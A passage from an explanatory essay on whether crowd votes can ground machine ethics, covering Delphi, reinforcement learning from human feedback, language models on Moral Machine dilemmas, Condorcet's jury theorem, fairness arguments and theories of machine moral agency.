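One way to reduce Delphi's errors is to collect more data where the model goes wrong. Researchers took about 78,000 questions that visitors had asked the website, many of them about race or gender, and had workers correct the answers. Retraining cut the failures on human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Another way is to add written rules. Given "mass genocide for greater good", the software splits the phrase into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, and applies ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then finds conflicts among the judgements and chooses the verdict that best resolves them. This improved accuracy on deliberately provocative questions by 3.7 percent but reduced it on ordinary ones by 2 percent. It also lets a person trace how the software reached a verdict,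 which partly addresses the complaint about missing reasons.

But the repairs weaken the original case for using a crowd. Jiang and colleagues had argued that learning from many people's judgements reduces the researchers' need to rely on their own values. When they choose Gert's rules and decide which of the crowd's views count as prejudice, they are relying on their own values again. That may well be an improvement, but the crowd's judgement is no longer final. Better wording, such as "most of our workers would call this rude", could partly preserve the distinction between describing and prescribing. A person can read that and disagree, but when a machine acts on the verdict, it becomes an instruction, however the developer words it.

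### How raters shape a language model

Delphi's workers at least judged conduct, while the people who help train a general-purpose language model mostly judge its answers. The standard method for training on these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

1. The developer trains a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers.
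2. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a paid rater picks the better one, usually following the developer's written guidelines.
3. From many such choices, software learns a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. It assumes that P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), which is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney study with each p written as eʳ.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

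This resembles a vote in that many people make pairwise comparisons and software combines them into one standard. But raters who do more comparisons have more influence, and the developer chooses the raters, the requests and the guidelines. Most comparisons, such as one between two explanations of tax law, have little to do with ethics. Even when the request describes a moral problem, raters judge which answer is better, and they may choose a polite, balanced answer over one whose conclusion they share.

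The last step can also turn a narrow preference into a near certainty. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer a to answer b, and the model was at first equally likely to give either. If training fully succeeds, the odds of a over b become

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 the model gives a 60 percent of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, so it gives a 98 percent of the time. Actual training rarely reaches this ideal result, but the example shows how a technical setting can decide whether the minority's answer ever appears.

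### Language models in front of the Moral Machine

Researchers have since put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models as text. They compare the models' preferences with those of the website's visitors, usually by calculating the same effects of age, number and so on for both and measuring the distance between the two sets of figures. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) began with four models. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) translated the dilemmas into 107 languages. The 52-model study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto followed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) then tested 75 configurations, including some models both with and without extended reasoning before they answer.

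| Study | Models | Agreement with visitors | Where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto, 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 | Broad agreement on humans over pets and more lives over fewer | More uncompromising than people, with PaLM 2 and Llama 2 furthest off |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | 19, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 | Only three, all from the Llama 3 and 3.1 series, within 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 2.45 | GPT-4o Mini gave nearly all-or-nothing answers |
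| bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025 | 52, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | Fairly close for commercial models and open ones above 10 billion parameters | Exaggerated preferences, and some reversed ones on status and fitness |
| Takemoto, 2026 | 75, from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters | Closer in larger models | Small models varied widely |

About 95 percent of the models in the newest study came out in 2024 or 2025, so none of these figures describes the latest systems. As model size increased, answers moved steadily but slowly closer to the visitors'. The distance was proportional to size to the power −0.10, so it fell about 21 percent with each tenfold increase in size, and halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size explained only half the variation, and the sizes of commercial models were estimates. Extended reasoning also brought models closer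 to the visitors, especially small ones.

The most consistent difference is that models exaggerate people's preferences. Visitors to the website spared humans over pets about 80 percent of the time, while versions of GPT-4 did so more than 95 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise describes models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic. Training on raters' comparisons could produce this pattern, as the 60 percent example shows, but there may be other causes.

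Updating a model can change its answers without anybody voting again. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of −0.7, while a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly, at 0.7. The visitors' figure was 0.1. Answers also vary with the language of the question. Llama 3.1 70B was one of the models closest to people overall, but its distance from people's answers was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.68 in Spanish. Jin and colleagues used Google Translate, so translation may account for some of the variation, but they found no general disadvantage for languages with fewer speakers.

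A smaller distance does not mean that a model makes better choices. Visitors' clicks favoured people of high status, so a model can reduce its distance by copying that bias. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured people of low status, which increased their distance. A model that ignored status would also have a larger distance than one that copied the bias, although ignoring status was the most common preference among visitors who used the sliders.

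### Simulated respondents

A designer might tell a model to reply as many different people and count the answers, instead of asking it for just one. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested this with three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They opened each prompt with a description such as "You are a conservative person" or "You are a man", and compared the answers with those of real Moral Machine visitors from the same group.

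Political descriptions changed the models' answers most, although real conservatives and progressives had answered much alike. GPT-4o favoured people of high status when playing a conservative and people of low status when playing a progressive. A simulated poll would therefore have shown a partisan split that the actual crowd did not have. With eight of the 14 descriptions, GPT-4o's answers were further from those of the matching group than its answers without a description were from those of visitors in general. GPT-3.5 improved with nearly every description, so the method can help, but a designer would have to ask real people as well to tell whether it had worked.

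A model could also decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out which cases to refer. If referring a case carries a penalty c and acting on a wrong prediction carries a penalty w, the case should go to a person whenever the model's chance of being right is below 1 − c/w. When a mistake is four times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 75 percent.

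One study tested eight models on predicting people's decisions about loans, hotel bookings, online comments and films. Without special instructions, one version of Qwen3.5 tended to act once its accuracy passed 56 percent, while a larger version tended to act only above 81 percent. Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. Training one of them to weigh the consequences almost eliminated the mistakes, as long as somebody supplied a reliable figure for its accuracy. Moral choices were only a side test, and OpenAI's content filters kept its two models out of it. For a moral choice, somebody would also have to put a figure on how bad it would be to act against a person's judgement.

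### Three people behind one decision

Suppose a driverless car can save either two pedestrians or its one passenger, and it saves the pedestrians. The manufacturer says people made this decision. Whether that is true depends on what those people did.

Dora judged this case on a website last year and chose the pedestrians. She can recognise the choice as hers, give her reasons, and say whether she still agrees. She might not agree, since people in the kidney studies departed from their usual answers to hard cases about one time in eight. Her vote was also one of many, and the car would probably have done the same without it. But she considered the facts of the case and reached a conclusion.

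Emil never saw the case. Software learned his weights from choices he made in other cases and applied them to this one. He can recognise his priorities if somebody shows them to him, but not the decision. Most of the food charity's participants who saw their learned models accepted them as the better account of their views. If Emil does the same, he is like a man who gave his bank a standing instruction and so chose the rule that produced the payment. If nobody shows him the weights, the manufacturer is relying on a guess about him. Even the charity's models, which had far more answers to learn from than the Moral Machine had from each visitor, were wrong about one choice in six. The manufacturer can at least check the guess by putting the case to Emil and comparing his answer with the model's, or by removing his weights from the average and seeing whether the outcome changes.

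Farah compares chatbot answers for a contractor. She once chose the kinder of two replies to a man who had quarrelled with his neighbour, and a developer used her choice, with a great many others, to train a language model that now runs in the car. She can recognise that comparison and perhaps something of the model's tone. She has never said how passengers should count against pedestrians, and no part of the model contains her opinion on that. To find out what difference she made, the developer would have to retrain the model without her choice. Talat and colleagues make a similar point about Delphi's workers, who neither knew nor controlled what became of their judgements. A Delphi worker is somewhat closer to Emil, because she would recognise her own rule about ignoring a friend's phone call if it came back to her unchanged.

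Farah's work influenced the car's behaviour, as did the writing of everyone whose text the model learned from, but that is not enough to make the decision hers. Citizens don't recognise each law as their own decision either, yet we say that they govern themselves. But they know that they are electing a legislature, and they can vote it out. Farah did not know that her answers would help steer a car, and she has no later vote in which to object.

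No one has yet asked Farah about cars, but the developer could show her a sample of the car's choices and ask whether she agrees with them. This would be worth doing, and her objections might lead to a better model.

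## Whether a vote can settle what is right

If Dora, Emil and Farah all approve of what the car did, the manufacturer can truthfully say that people support the decision, but the car may still have done the wrong thing. Even if most people would save the pedestrians, it does not follow that the car ought to. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that researchers in machine ethics often make this inference and that it is logically unsound. It needs a further premise connecting what people think with what a machine ought to do.

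Supporters of voting could use either of two claims as that premise. The first is that a large crowd is likely to get the answer right. The second is that people who disagree are owed a fair procedure, whatever the right answer is. Both lead to a machine that follows the majority, but the choice of voters depends on the aim. If it is accuracy, people with good judgement should vote, whereas if it is fairness, the votes should go to the people who have to live with the result, even if their judgement is poor.

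### Why a crowd might be right

The argument from accuracy has three premises.

1. The dilemma has a correct answer.
2. Each person is more likely than not to find it.
3. People make their mistakes independently, so that one person's error does not make another's more likely.

If all three hold, the majority of a large crowd is almost certain to be right, and a designer who wants the machine to act rightly should make it follow the majority. The mathematics is known as the jury theorem, which Condorcet also published in 1785. For an odd number n of people who choose between two options, each with probability p of being right,

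P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k people are right.

| Each person's accuracy | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 75 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 25 percent | 2 percent |

Size helps because chance matters less in a big group. If eleven people are each right 60 percent of the time, they give 6.6 right answers on average, but the number typically varies by about 1.6, so quite often only five of them, a minority, are right. A hundred and one such people give 60.6 right answers on average, with a typical variation of 4.9, and the number has to fall by more than twice that variation for the majority to be wrong. By the same arithmetic, a large crowd is almost certain to be wrong when its members are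 usually wrong.

Condorcet's theorem goes beyond the earlier point that people's inconsistencies cancel out in a large crowd, which reveals only what people generally think. Where the theorem applies, the crowd's vote reveals what is true. Enthusiasts tend to forget that although a crowd of 101 does better than any one of its members, it does not do better than an outside judge who is right 99 percent of the time.

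### Mistakes that everybody shares

Noothigattu and colleagues quote the hope of Conitzer and colleagues that a system built from many people's views may be morally better than any individual because "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" are "washed out in the aggregate". Calling the mistakes "idiosyncratic" assumes that people make them independently. Suppose that in half of all dilemmas everyone adopts the opinion of the same newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time, and that in the other half people judge for themselves with the same accuracy. Each person is right 60 percent of the time, but the majority of 101 people is right only 79 percent of the time, and no crowd, however large, can exceed 80 percent.

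Visitors to the Moral Machine could make the same errors without having read the same newspaper, because they all answered the same question. If the pictures or the choice of characters misled one visitor, they probably misled others in the same direction. The problem would be worse with a thousand respondents simulated by one language model, since they would share most of their errors.

Prejudice is a shared mistake of this kind, and average accuracy can hide it. Suppose people are 70 percent accurate in three quarters of dilemmas, but a common prejudice lowers their accuracy to 30 percent in the rest. Their overall accuracy is still 60 percent, but a large crowd's vote will be right in almost all of the ordinary cases and wrong in almost all of the others. One person picked at random would still be right in 30 percent of the cases where prejudice matters. James Grimmelmann, a law professor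 at Cornell, told The Outline for its article *What would the average human do?* that crowdsourcing makes a machine ethical or unethical in the way that large numbers of people are. The site also asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the voting algorithm's creators, whom the system would kill in various crashes, and the system chose to kill a homeless person rather than someone with a home.

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the survey prompts such prejudices as well as recording them. A visitor who has to choose between a large woman and a fit man, and knows almost nothing else about them, will look for some difference to go on, and the site supplies only size and sex. The categories also don't measure what they seem to. She notes that many homeless people are war veterans and that some cancer researchers dress like homeless people. Bigman and Gray's finding that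 most people chose equal treatment when they could supports her claim that the survey prompts prejudice. It also suggests that people's moral competence depends partly on the question, so a designer may be able to raise it by asking a better one.

Nobody has a good way to measure that competence. Checking people's answers requires knowing the right ones, and a designer who knew the right answers to moral dilemmas would not need a crowd. The votes themselves do not reveal it either, because a split of 60 percent to 40 percent is equally likely whether each voter is right 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. A designer could test people on cases where the answer seems beyond dispute, such as whether to save a child or a cat, but success there would be little evidence of their accuracy on the cases that divide them.

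This uncertainty greatly affects what the designer can learn from a vote. Suppose he starts with no idea which of two options is right and believes that each voter is 60 percent accurate. Each vote for an option should then multiply the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against should divide them by 1.5, so only the margin matters. A result of 51 to 50 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, the same as one person's opinion, while 61 to 40 gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. If the designer instead believes that voters are 40 percent accurate, the 61 to 40 result gives odds of about 5,000 to 1 against the majority. If he finds the two beliefs equally plausible, he learns nothing from any result about which option is right.

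The philosopher Hubert Etienne rejects the argument from accuracy entirely. In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a summary of Etienne's paper of the same name, Rigley (2022) quotes Etienne's claim that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". As a general rule, this is partly wrong. A crowd whose members each know only slightly more than nothing can be very accurate if their errors are independent. But such a crowd would not have reasoned, and it could not explain its answer. Etienne also complains that the site's visitors gave a first reaction instead of working out what was right. This counts against the second premise, since people's first reactions to an unfamiliar crash may well be no better than chance.

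Members of the Moral Machine team have replied to the charge that ordinary people are too naive for such questions. They concede that experts should write the regulations and that a referendum should not settle them, though the experts may use public opinion to break a tie when they cannot agree. On this view the crowd's accuracy matters much less, because experts check the answer. This arrangement is also very different from having a car act on the crowd's average by itself.

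### Scoring well on dilemmas

The first premise, that the dilemma has a correct answer, raises a separate problem. LaCroix mainly criticises the use of moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data with a method for scoring systems on it. For a program that recognises photographs, the data are labelled pictures, and a score of 85 percent means that the program named the right object in 85 percent of them. Researchers who score a program on the Moral Machine's dilemmas have no labels that give the correct answers, so they use the most popular answers instead. The score then measures how closely the program agrees with the respondents. LaCroix says that this uses survey data as a substitute for moral facts.

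LaCroix thinks this misunderstands the purpose of moral dilemmas, which he says have no right answer by design. Philosophers use them as what Daniel Dennett called intuition pumps, stories that draw out a reaction, and then change one detail to see whether the reaction changes. Foot wanted to know why people accept the driver's choice but reject the judge's, not what tram drivers should do, and she meant her explanation to help with the ethics of abortion. The result has the form "if your intuitions are like this, then this explains them", so someone with different intuitions has not made an error that a benchmark could mark.

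That last claim goes too far. Foot thought that her driver should steer towards the one man, and a utilitarian would agree for different reasons. The case is hard because people disagree about moral theory, but their disagreement does not show that every answer is equally good. LaCroix says in a footnote that dilemmas could be used to check a machine's behaviour if philosophers established utilitarianism as the correct theory. He would do better to object that there is no agreed set of correct answers. That is enough to undermine the benchmarks. It also undermines the use of the jury theorem here, since nobody can confirm either that there is a right answer or that the crowd tends to find it.

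LaCroix worries that this mistake will lead companies, which now do most AI research, to advertise a car as ethical because it scores well on trolley cases. Such a score would also leave out most of what makes a car safe. He describes the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The software apparently kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a person or some other object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car faced no dilemma, so a car that agreed with the public about every dilemma on the website could have killed her in the same way.

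### One crash or a rule for every crash

Jaques has a deeper objection than prejudice, one that would apply even to a crowd of excellent judges. A person who swerves makes one choice, but a program applies a policy to every car that runs it. As she puts it, "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Judging a rule therefore requires asking what kind of world it would create, which a visitor cannot see by looking at one crash.

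She tests several rules in this way. If cars always avoided children at the expense of old people, a supermarket car park where children dart about would be deadly for the elderly, who would in effect lose the freedom to go shopping. If cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. If cars spared only people who cross legally, the penalty for jaywalking would be death, which nobody would enact into law. She quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who makes the general point that a series of transactions can each be fair and still add up to a disaster.

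The car park example is exaggerated. Crashes in which a car must hit one person or another are rare, so the elderly would face a slightly higher risk rather than near-certain death. But the extra risk would fall on the same people every day, and they would know it. The argument is also weaker for age than for sex or wealth, because almost everybody who is old was once young. A rule that favours the young therefore treats people more equally over a whole life than it does at any one time. A woman of seventy may still reasonably object that the rule puts her at greater risk now.

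Thinking about policy also raises options that the website leaves out. A town can build more crossings, put up guardrails and improve drivers' sight lines so that fewer cars face the choice. For the crashes that remain, Jaques suggests that the fairest rule may involve chance, because people endangered only by bad luck have equal claims to be saved. This is close to tossing a coin, which would suit those who think the duty is only to save one or the other.

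None of this rules out asking people, who can vote on policies as well as on crashes. Jaques hopes that someone can turn policy questions into a game as fun as the Moral Machine. The team's own example, in which two programs kill the same number of people but different proportions of passengers and cyclists, is a policy question. A public panel on principles would suit it better than a choice between two pictures.

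### A fair way to disagree

The argument from fairness does not need the crowd to be right, or even a correct answer to exist.

1. People disagree about whom a machine should put at risk, and discussion does not bring them to agree.
2. The machine must follow some rule, and everyone on the road will live under it.
3. When people who disagree must live under one rule, none of them is entitled to impose a private opinion on the rest, and each has a claim to an equal say.
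4. A vote gives each of them an equal say.

A machine that puts moral choices to a vote should follow the result, even when the result is wrong. A citizen can think a tax unjust and still accept that parliament had the authority to levy it. In the same way, somebody who thinks a car should protect its passengers could accept a car that does not, if the vote went that way.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, proposes a wider process that he calls society-in-the-loop. Engineers already use the term "human in the loop" for a person who supervises an automated system and corrects it. Rahwan argues that a system affecting a whole society needs that society to supervise it, and that the society's members must first agree on the trade-offs they will accept. In the version he and his colleagues describe, engineers explain what the machines can do. Philosophers and lawyers propose how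 the machines ought to behave and look for hidden dangers. Behavioural scientists measure what the public expects, which is the Moral Machine's role. Regulators monitor how the machines perform on the road, publish the figures and put pressure on companies, and then the process begins again. Surveys are only one part of this process, and no single vote settles how the machines should behave.

Procaccia defends the voting algorithm more directly. He told The Outline that it was a proof of concept, not ready for use, and that its appeal depends on whether one believes in democracy. He said he believes in it, even though people sometimes make decisions he disagrees with. This is a good answer to people who complain only that the crowd chose badly. But the answer works only if the algorithm resembles the democracies he has in mind, and four features of real elections put that in doubt.

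A general election gives citizens equal standing because every adult citizen may vote and every vote counts the same. The algorithm's decisions would apply to everyone on the road, but only people who had heard of a website took part, and averaging gives the most predictable of them more influence. The participants also did not know that they were voting. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that the site's original purpose was to understand how people make such decisions, and that their own work began when they realised that the data could also be used to automate them. If a government treated an old opinion poll as an election, few of the losers would accept the result.

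Before an election, candidates have to defend their plans and opponents can answer them, whereas visitors to the site clicked alone and gave no reasons. Etienne thinks this disqualifies the whole approach, because people decide which of two lives to save by reasoning and arguing, not by voting, and each has a right to an opinion. In his 2019 Oxford talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, he also called theories of computational social choice a great danger to democracies. He is right that the algorithm lacks debate, but he overstates the contrast between voting and reasoning. Legislatures debate and then vote on speed limits, road design and ambulance budgets, all of which affect who lives.

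A majority in a constitutional democracy may not do whatever it likes to a minority, and Jaques cites the protections in the United States Constitution as evidence that nobody treats a majority's preferences as a sufficient guide. Baum and Slavkovik add a condition, proposed by the economist Amartya Sen in 1970, that leaves some decisions to individuals rather than to a vote. Their example is a person who considers nudity wrong and wants a phone that blocks nude images. A poll of all phone owners should not overrule her. Sen also proved that no voting rule can always satisfy both this condition and some other reasonable ones. The condition is harder to apply to cars. Some European researchers have proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how much their car favors them over other people in an accident. Unlike the phone's owner, who decides only what she sees, a passenger who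 set the knob would be deciding about other people's safety.

The losers of an election have a reason to accept the result because they can try again in a few years. The weights in the voting algorithm, however, come from answers that people gave by 2017. If a carmaker installed them, those answers could still guide how cars behave long after many of the people who gave them had changed their minds.

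A government could fix much of this by drawing a representative sample, telling people that their answers will guide real cars, publishing the arguments on each side, forbidding some options in advance and repeating the vote every few years. These changes would make the procedure fairer but also give voters more reason to exaggerate. Whoever prints the ballot can cheat too. Baum shows a ballot from the sham 1938 referendum on Germany's annexation of Austria, where the circle for "yes" was much larger than the circle for "no".

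Even a perfectly run vote would leave some moral decisions to the people who run it. Baum and Slavkovik argue that a vote moves the moral reasoning elsewhere and often hides it. To show how much depends on later steps, they use the example of a program that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War, from a website. Suppose there is one point in favour of removing the picture (it protects children) and two in favour of leaving it up (it is in the public domain and is historically important). If an option needs two points in its favour to be permissible, the program may only leave the picture up. If a single point against an option rules it out, the program may do neither, because each option has something against it. A survey on which of two outcomes is better only ranks them, so somebody still has to decide whether the better one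 is good enough.

### A rule against the majority

Germany bars driverless cars from acting on some of the crowd's preferences. Its ethics commission's 2017 code ruled out distinctions by age, sex, and physical or mental condition, and parliament made the core of this law in 2021. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a driverless car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. When the code appeared, The Outline pointed out that it would rule out the voting algorithm as built, since most of the algorithm's features describe what kind of person might die.

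Elected representatives passed the law after a public debate, courts can review it, and a later parliament can repeal it. By the standards of the argument from fairness, it has a better claim to obedience than the survey does. A defender of the vote could object that an elite is imposing its views on a public that would rather save the young, but that objection applies more to the commission than to the law. The public may not disagree with the law, if Bigman and Gray's results are a better guide to public opinion than the website's.

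The law also leaves open whether a car should steer towards one person to avoid five. The commission had forbidden setting victims off against one another, but it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, and lawyers still find the position ambiguous. The crowd might have a proper role here. *What should AI see?* (2022) defends surveys for cases with no clear ethical solution, where good reasons support either choice, and cites the philosopher Jason Millar's view that engineers and manufacturers should not make such choices for everybody else. A legislature could first remove the options that violate people's rights, and then consult the public about the rest. The result would carry more weight than a survey that conflicted with the rule against discrimination, because whichever option won would already have passed a moral test.

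### What kind of thing a moral claim is

How much a vote could show about what is right also depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* lists some of the unsettled questions, including whether moral judgements can be true or false, and whether their truth is objective or ultimately depends on our attitudes.

If moral claims are objective, some answer to a dilemma may be right whatever anyone thinks, just as the distance to the moon doesn't depend on opinion. A vote is then evidence at best. It can be strong evidence if the jury theorem's premises hold, but it is misleading if the voters share a prejudice, so a sensible designer would compare it with other evidence. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a procedure of this kind based on reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles to fit their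 judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. People would then act on a popular verdict only if it still seemed right after they had compared it with principles.

Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some society. This view is the most favourable to voting, because a good enough survey of a society's standards would come close to establishing what is right there. But the Moral Machine pools answers from all over the world, and a worldwide average need not match any one society's standards. The team expects, for example, that a car which protects law-abiding pedestrians at the expense of jaywalkers would be well received in the Netherlands and Singapore but might cause anger in Sweden and Britain, so for a relativist the right program could differ between countries. People's clicks can also differ from their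 society's standards. Visitors favoured the rich in their choices, then set the slider for status to equal. And if the majority's opinion simply is the standard, a campaigner against a common prejudice is wrong until she persuades the majority. Relativists usually avoid this result by saying that she appeals to deeper principles her society already accepts, but then counting opinions about particular crashes no longer settles what is right.

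Others hold that moral claims express attitudes and do not describe facts. On this view, saying "it is wrong to hit the child" voices disapproval, much as booing does. LaCroix considers the objection that, if there are no moral facts, social acceptance is the best standard available and the Moral Machine's data are the right tool. He grants this but replies that it is beside the point, because researchers often present a measure of acceptance as a measure of ethics. He may be granting too much. If moral claims express attitudes, a survey finding that 70 percent of people disapprove of something is not itself a moral claim, because it describes disapproval and does not express it. A reader can believe the figures and still approve. To reach a moral verdict from them, she must also favour doing what most people approve of, and this view of ethics does not require her to.

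The argument from fairness depends less on these disputes, since people need a way to live together whether or not a moral truth exists. But its third premise, that each person is entitled to an equal say, is a moral claim that a vote cannot establish. Someone who rejected that premise would have no reason to accept the result of a vote on it.

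## Whether a machine can be a moral decision-maker at all

In the disputed voting systems, people make the moral judgements and the machine carries out the result. If a machine could judge for itself, its designer might not need a crowd. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether one could, partly because they define "moral agent" very differently. The loosest definition includes even a wristwatch, while only human beings have so far met the strictest.

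### Four kinds of ethical machine

The wristwatch example comes from the philosopher James Moor's 2009 article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, whose classification many later writers have adopted.

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anybody intended them. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and pays out the right amount.
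- An explicit ethical agent can pick out what matters ethically in many different situations and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Moor had to take his example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about things. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

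Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents. Such machines would be useful, and researchers would not first have to settle whether a machine can be conscious.

The line between implicit and explicit agents is hard to draw. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, imagine a driverless car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, because its program treats the greatest total happiness as the right result. They count the car as a very simple explicit agent. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would disagree. In their view, a machine that picks the largest number from a table is no more engaged in ethics than a calculator is. A person who is trying to apply utilitarianism, however, can still be a utilitarian even if he keeps getting the sums wrong.

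They also object that Moor's distinction depends on a machine's internal logic, which outsiders often cannot examine. They propose two conditions that an observer could check instead. First, some ethical theory must partly predict what the machine does, and do so better than any other known theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose the actions that the theory calls ethical. If the maker of a robot floor cleaner can prove that it will never push a toddler down the stairs, the cleaner is an implicit agent. If it then does push one, it is defective, like a toaster that electrocutes somebody. If the maker can show only that the cleaner takes such dangers into account and generally avoids them, it is an explicit agent, and an accident raises the question of whether it had a good excuse.

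The second condition oddly implies that a machine stops being an explicit agent once its good behaviour is certain. We don't say that about people. A woman is still a moral agent even if her friends are completely sure she would never steal from them.

Moor wrote that sophisticated explicit agents existed only in science fiction. That claim is harder to defend now that a language model can read about a family quarrel, say which considerations conflict and suggest a way through. Language models may well meet both of the conditions that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues set, because the principles that developers write for their models predict some of the models' behaviour, but no developer can guarantee that a model will always follow them. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, think it is a mistake to call any of these machines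 "ethical". They call the cash machine reliable, but say that calling it honest is like a child calling a favourite doll good. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses how useful Moor's categories are to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

### Agency with and without a mind

Two accounts of moral agency lead to opposite answers about whether a machine can be a moral decision-maker. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) develops the functional account, on which an agent needs no mind. When a machine in internal state s receives an input i, its transition rules T take it to a new state, T(s, i). The machine is an agent if it has three properties.

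- Interactivity: an input changes the machine's state.
- Autonomy: the machine can also change its state without an input.
- Adaptability: the machine can change T, the rules themselves.

A learning thermostat has all three. It turns the heating up when a room gets cold, turns it down at midnight by its own clock, and revises its schedule as it learns when the family is at home.

Floridi and Sanders turn the agent into a moral agent by adding a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that the nursery must never fall below 16 degrees, the thermostat is evil if it lets the temperature drop below that even once. By the same standard nearly every adult is evil, so "good" and "evil" can't mean quite what they mean in ordinary speech.

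Whether something is an agent also depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. The family sees a thermostat whose rules change from week to week. The engineer who wrote its software sees a fixed program working on new data, and at that level the device does not adapt. The account is useful because it lets us call a company or an animal the source of a harm without first showing that it has a mind, though it can look like a way to get any answer one wants. Floridi and Sanders also separate moral agency from responsibility, and do not claim that anyone should blame the thermostat.

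The stricter account, often called the standard view, requires mental states. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, set out the version that the philosopher Deborah Johnson gave in 2006. A being acts morally when four things are true:

1. It causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state made up of its own desires, beliefs and other intentional states, which together give it a reason to act.
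3. That internal state directly causes the event.
4. The event has some effect of moral importance.

Johnson thinks computers fail the second and third conditions. We can explain what a computer does by its causes, but not by what it wanted. She adds that a computer's purposes come from its designers even when it operates independently, because it remains a product of human decisions.

If being shaped by others ruled out moral agency, as that last point implies, no human would be a moral agent. Parents supply a child's genes and much of its upbringing, and both shape the reasons the child will later act on. That leaves Johnson's claim about mental states, which the best-known arguments against machine moral agency all depend on in some way.

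### Consciousness and moral understanding

1. A moral agent must understand what is at stake, for example that a burn hurts and that a broken promise can humiliate somebody.
2. That kind of understanding requires conscious experience.
3. Machines have no conscious experience.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

Supporters of the second premise say that a person judges a situation well partly through compassion and other moral emotions, which are felt. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is often used to support the same premise. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by looking up the symbols in a manual. People outside think he understands the messages, but he is only matching shapes. A program that writes movingly about grief might be doing the same.

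Most people in this debate accept the third premise, but Behdadi and Munthe point out that they seldom defend it. The philosopher Kenneth Himma has argued that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could be conscious, though nobody has a test that would settle the question.

The best reply to the argument is to accept the third premise and dispute the second. Understanding a situation lets a person notice that a quiet guest is upset, see that one new fact changes the whole situation, and explain why. Behdadi and Munthe argue that we can describe such abilities as dispositions, which are tendencies to respond appropriately in the right circumstances. A machine could have these dispositions without feeling anything. Moor compares this to chess, which programs play very well without being conscious. Anyone who grants that a machine has all these abilities but denies that it understands has to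 say what is missing and what difference it makes.

One objection to the chess comparison is that the rules of chess fix what counts as winning, no matter who wins or why, while morality may also depend on who acts and why. Sison and Redín, who follow Aristotle, hold that moral goodness is inseparable from the person who acts. A visit to a sick friend is worth less to the friend if the visitor says and does all the right things but cares about nobody. The chess comparison therefore shows that a machine might do much of what a moral agent does without being conscious. Whether it would be a moral agent depends on whether morality is about more than what gets done.

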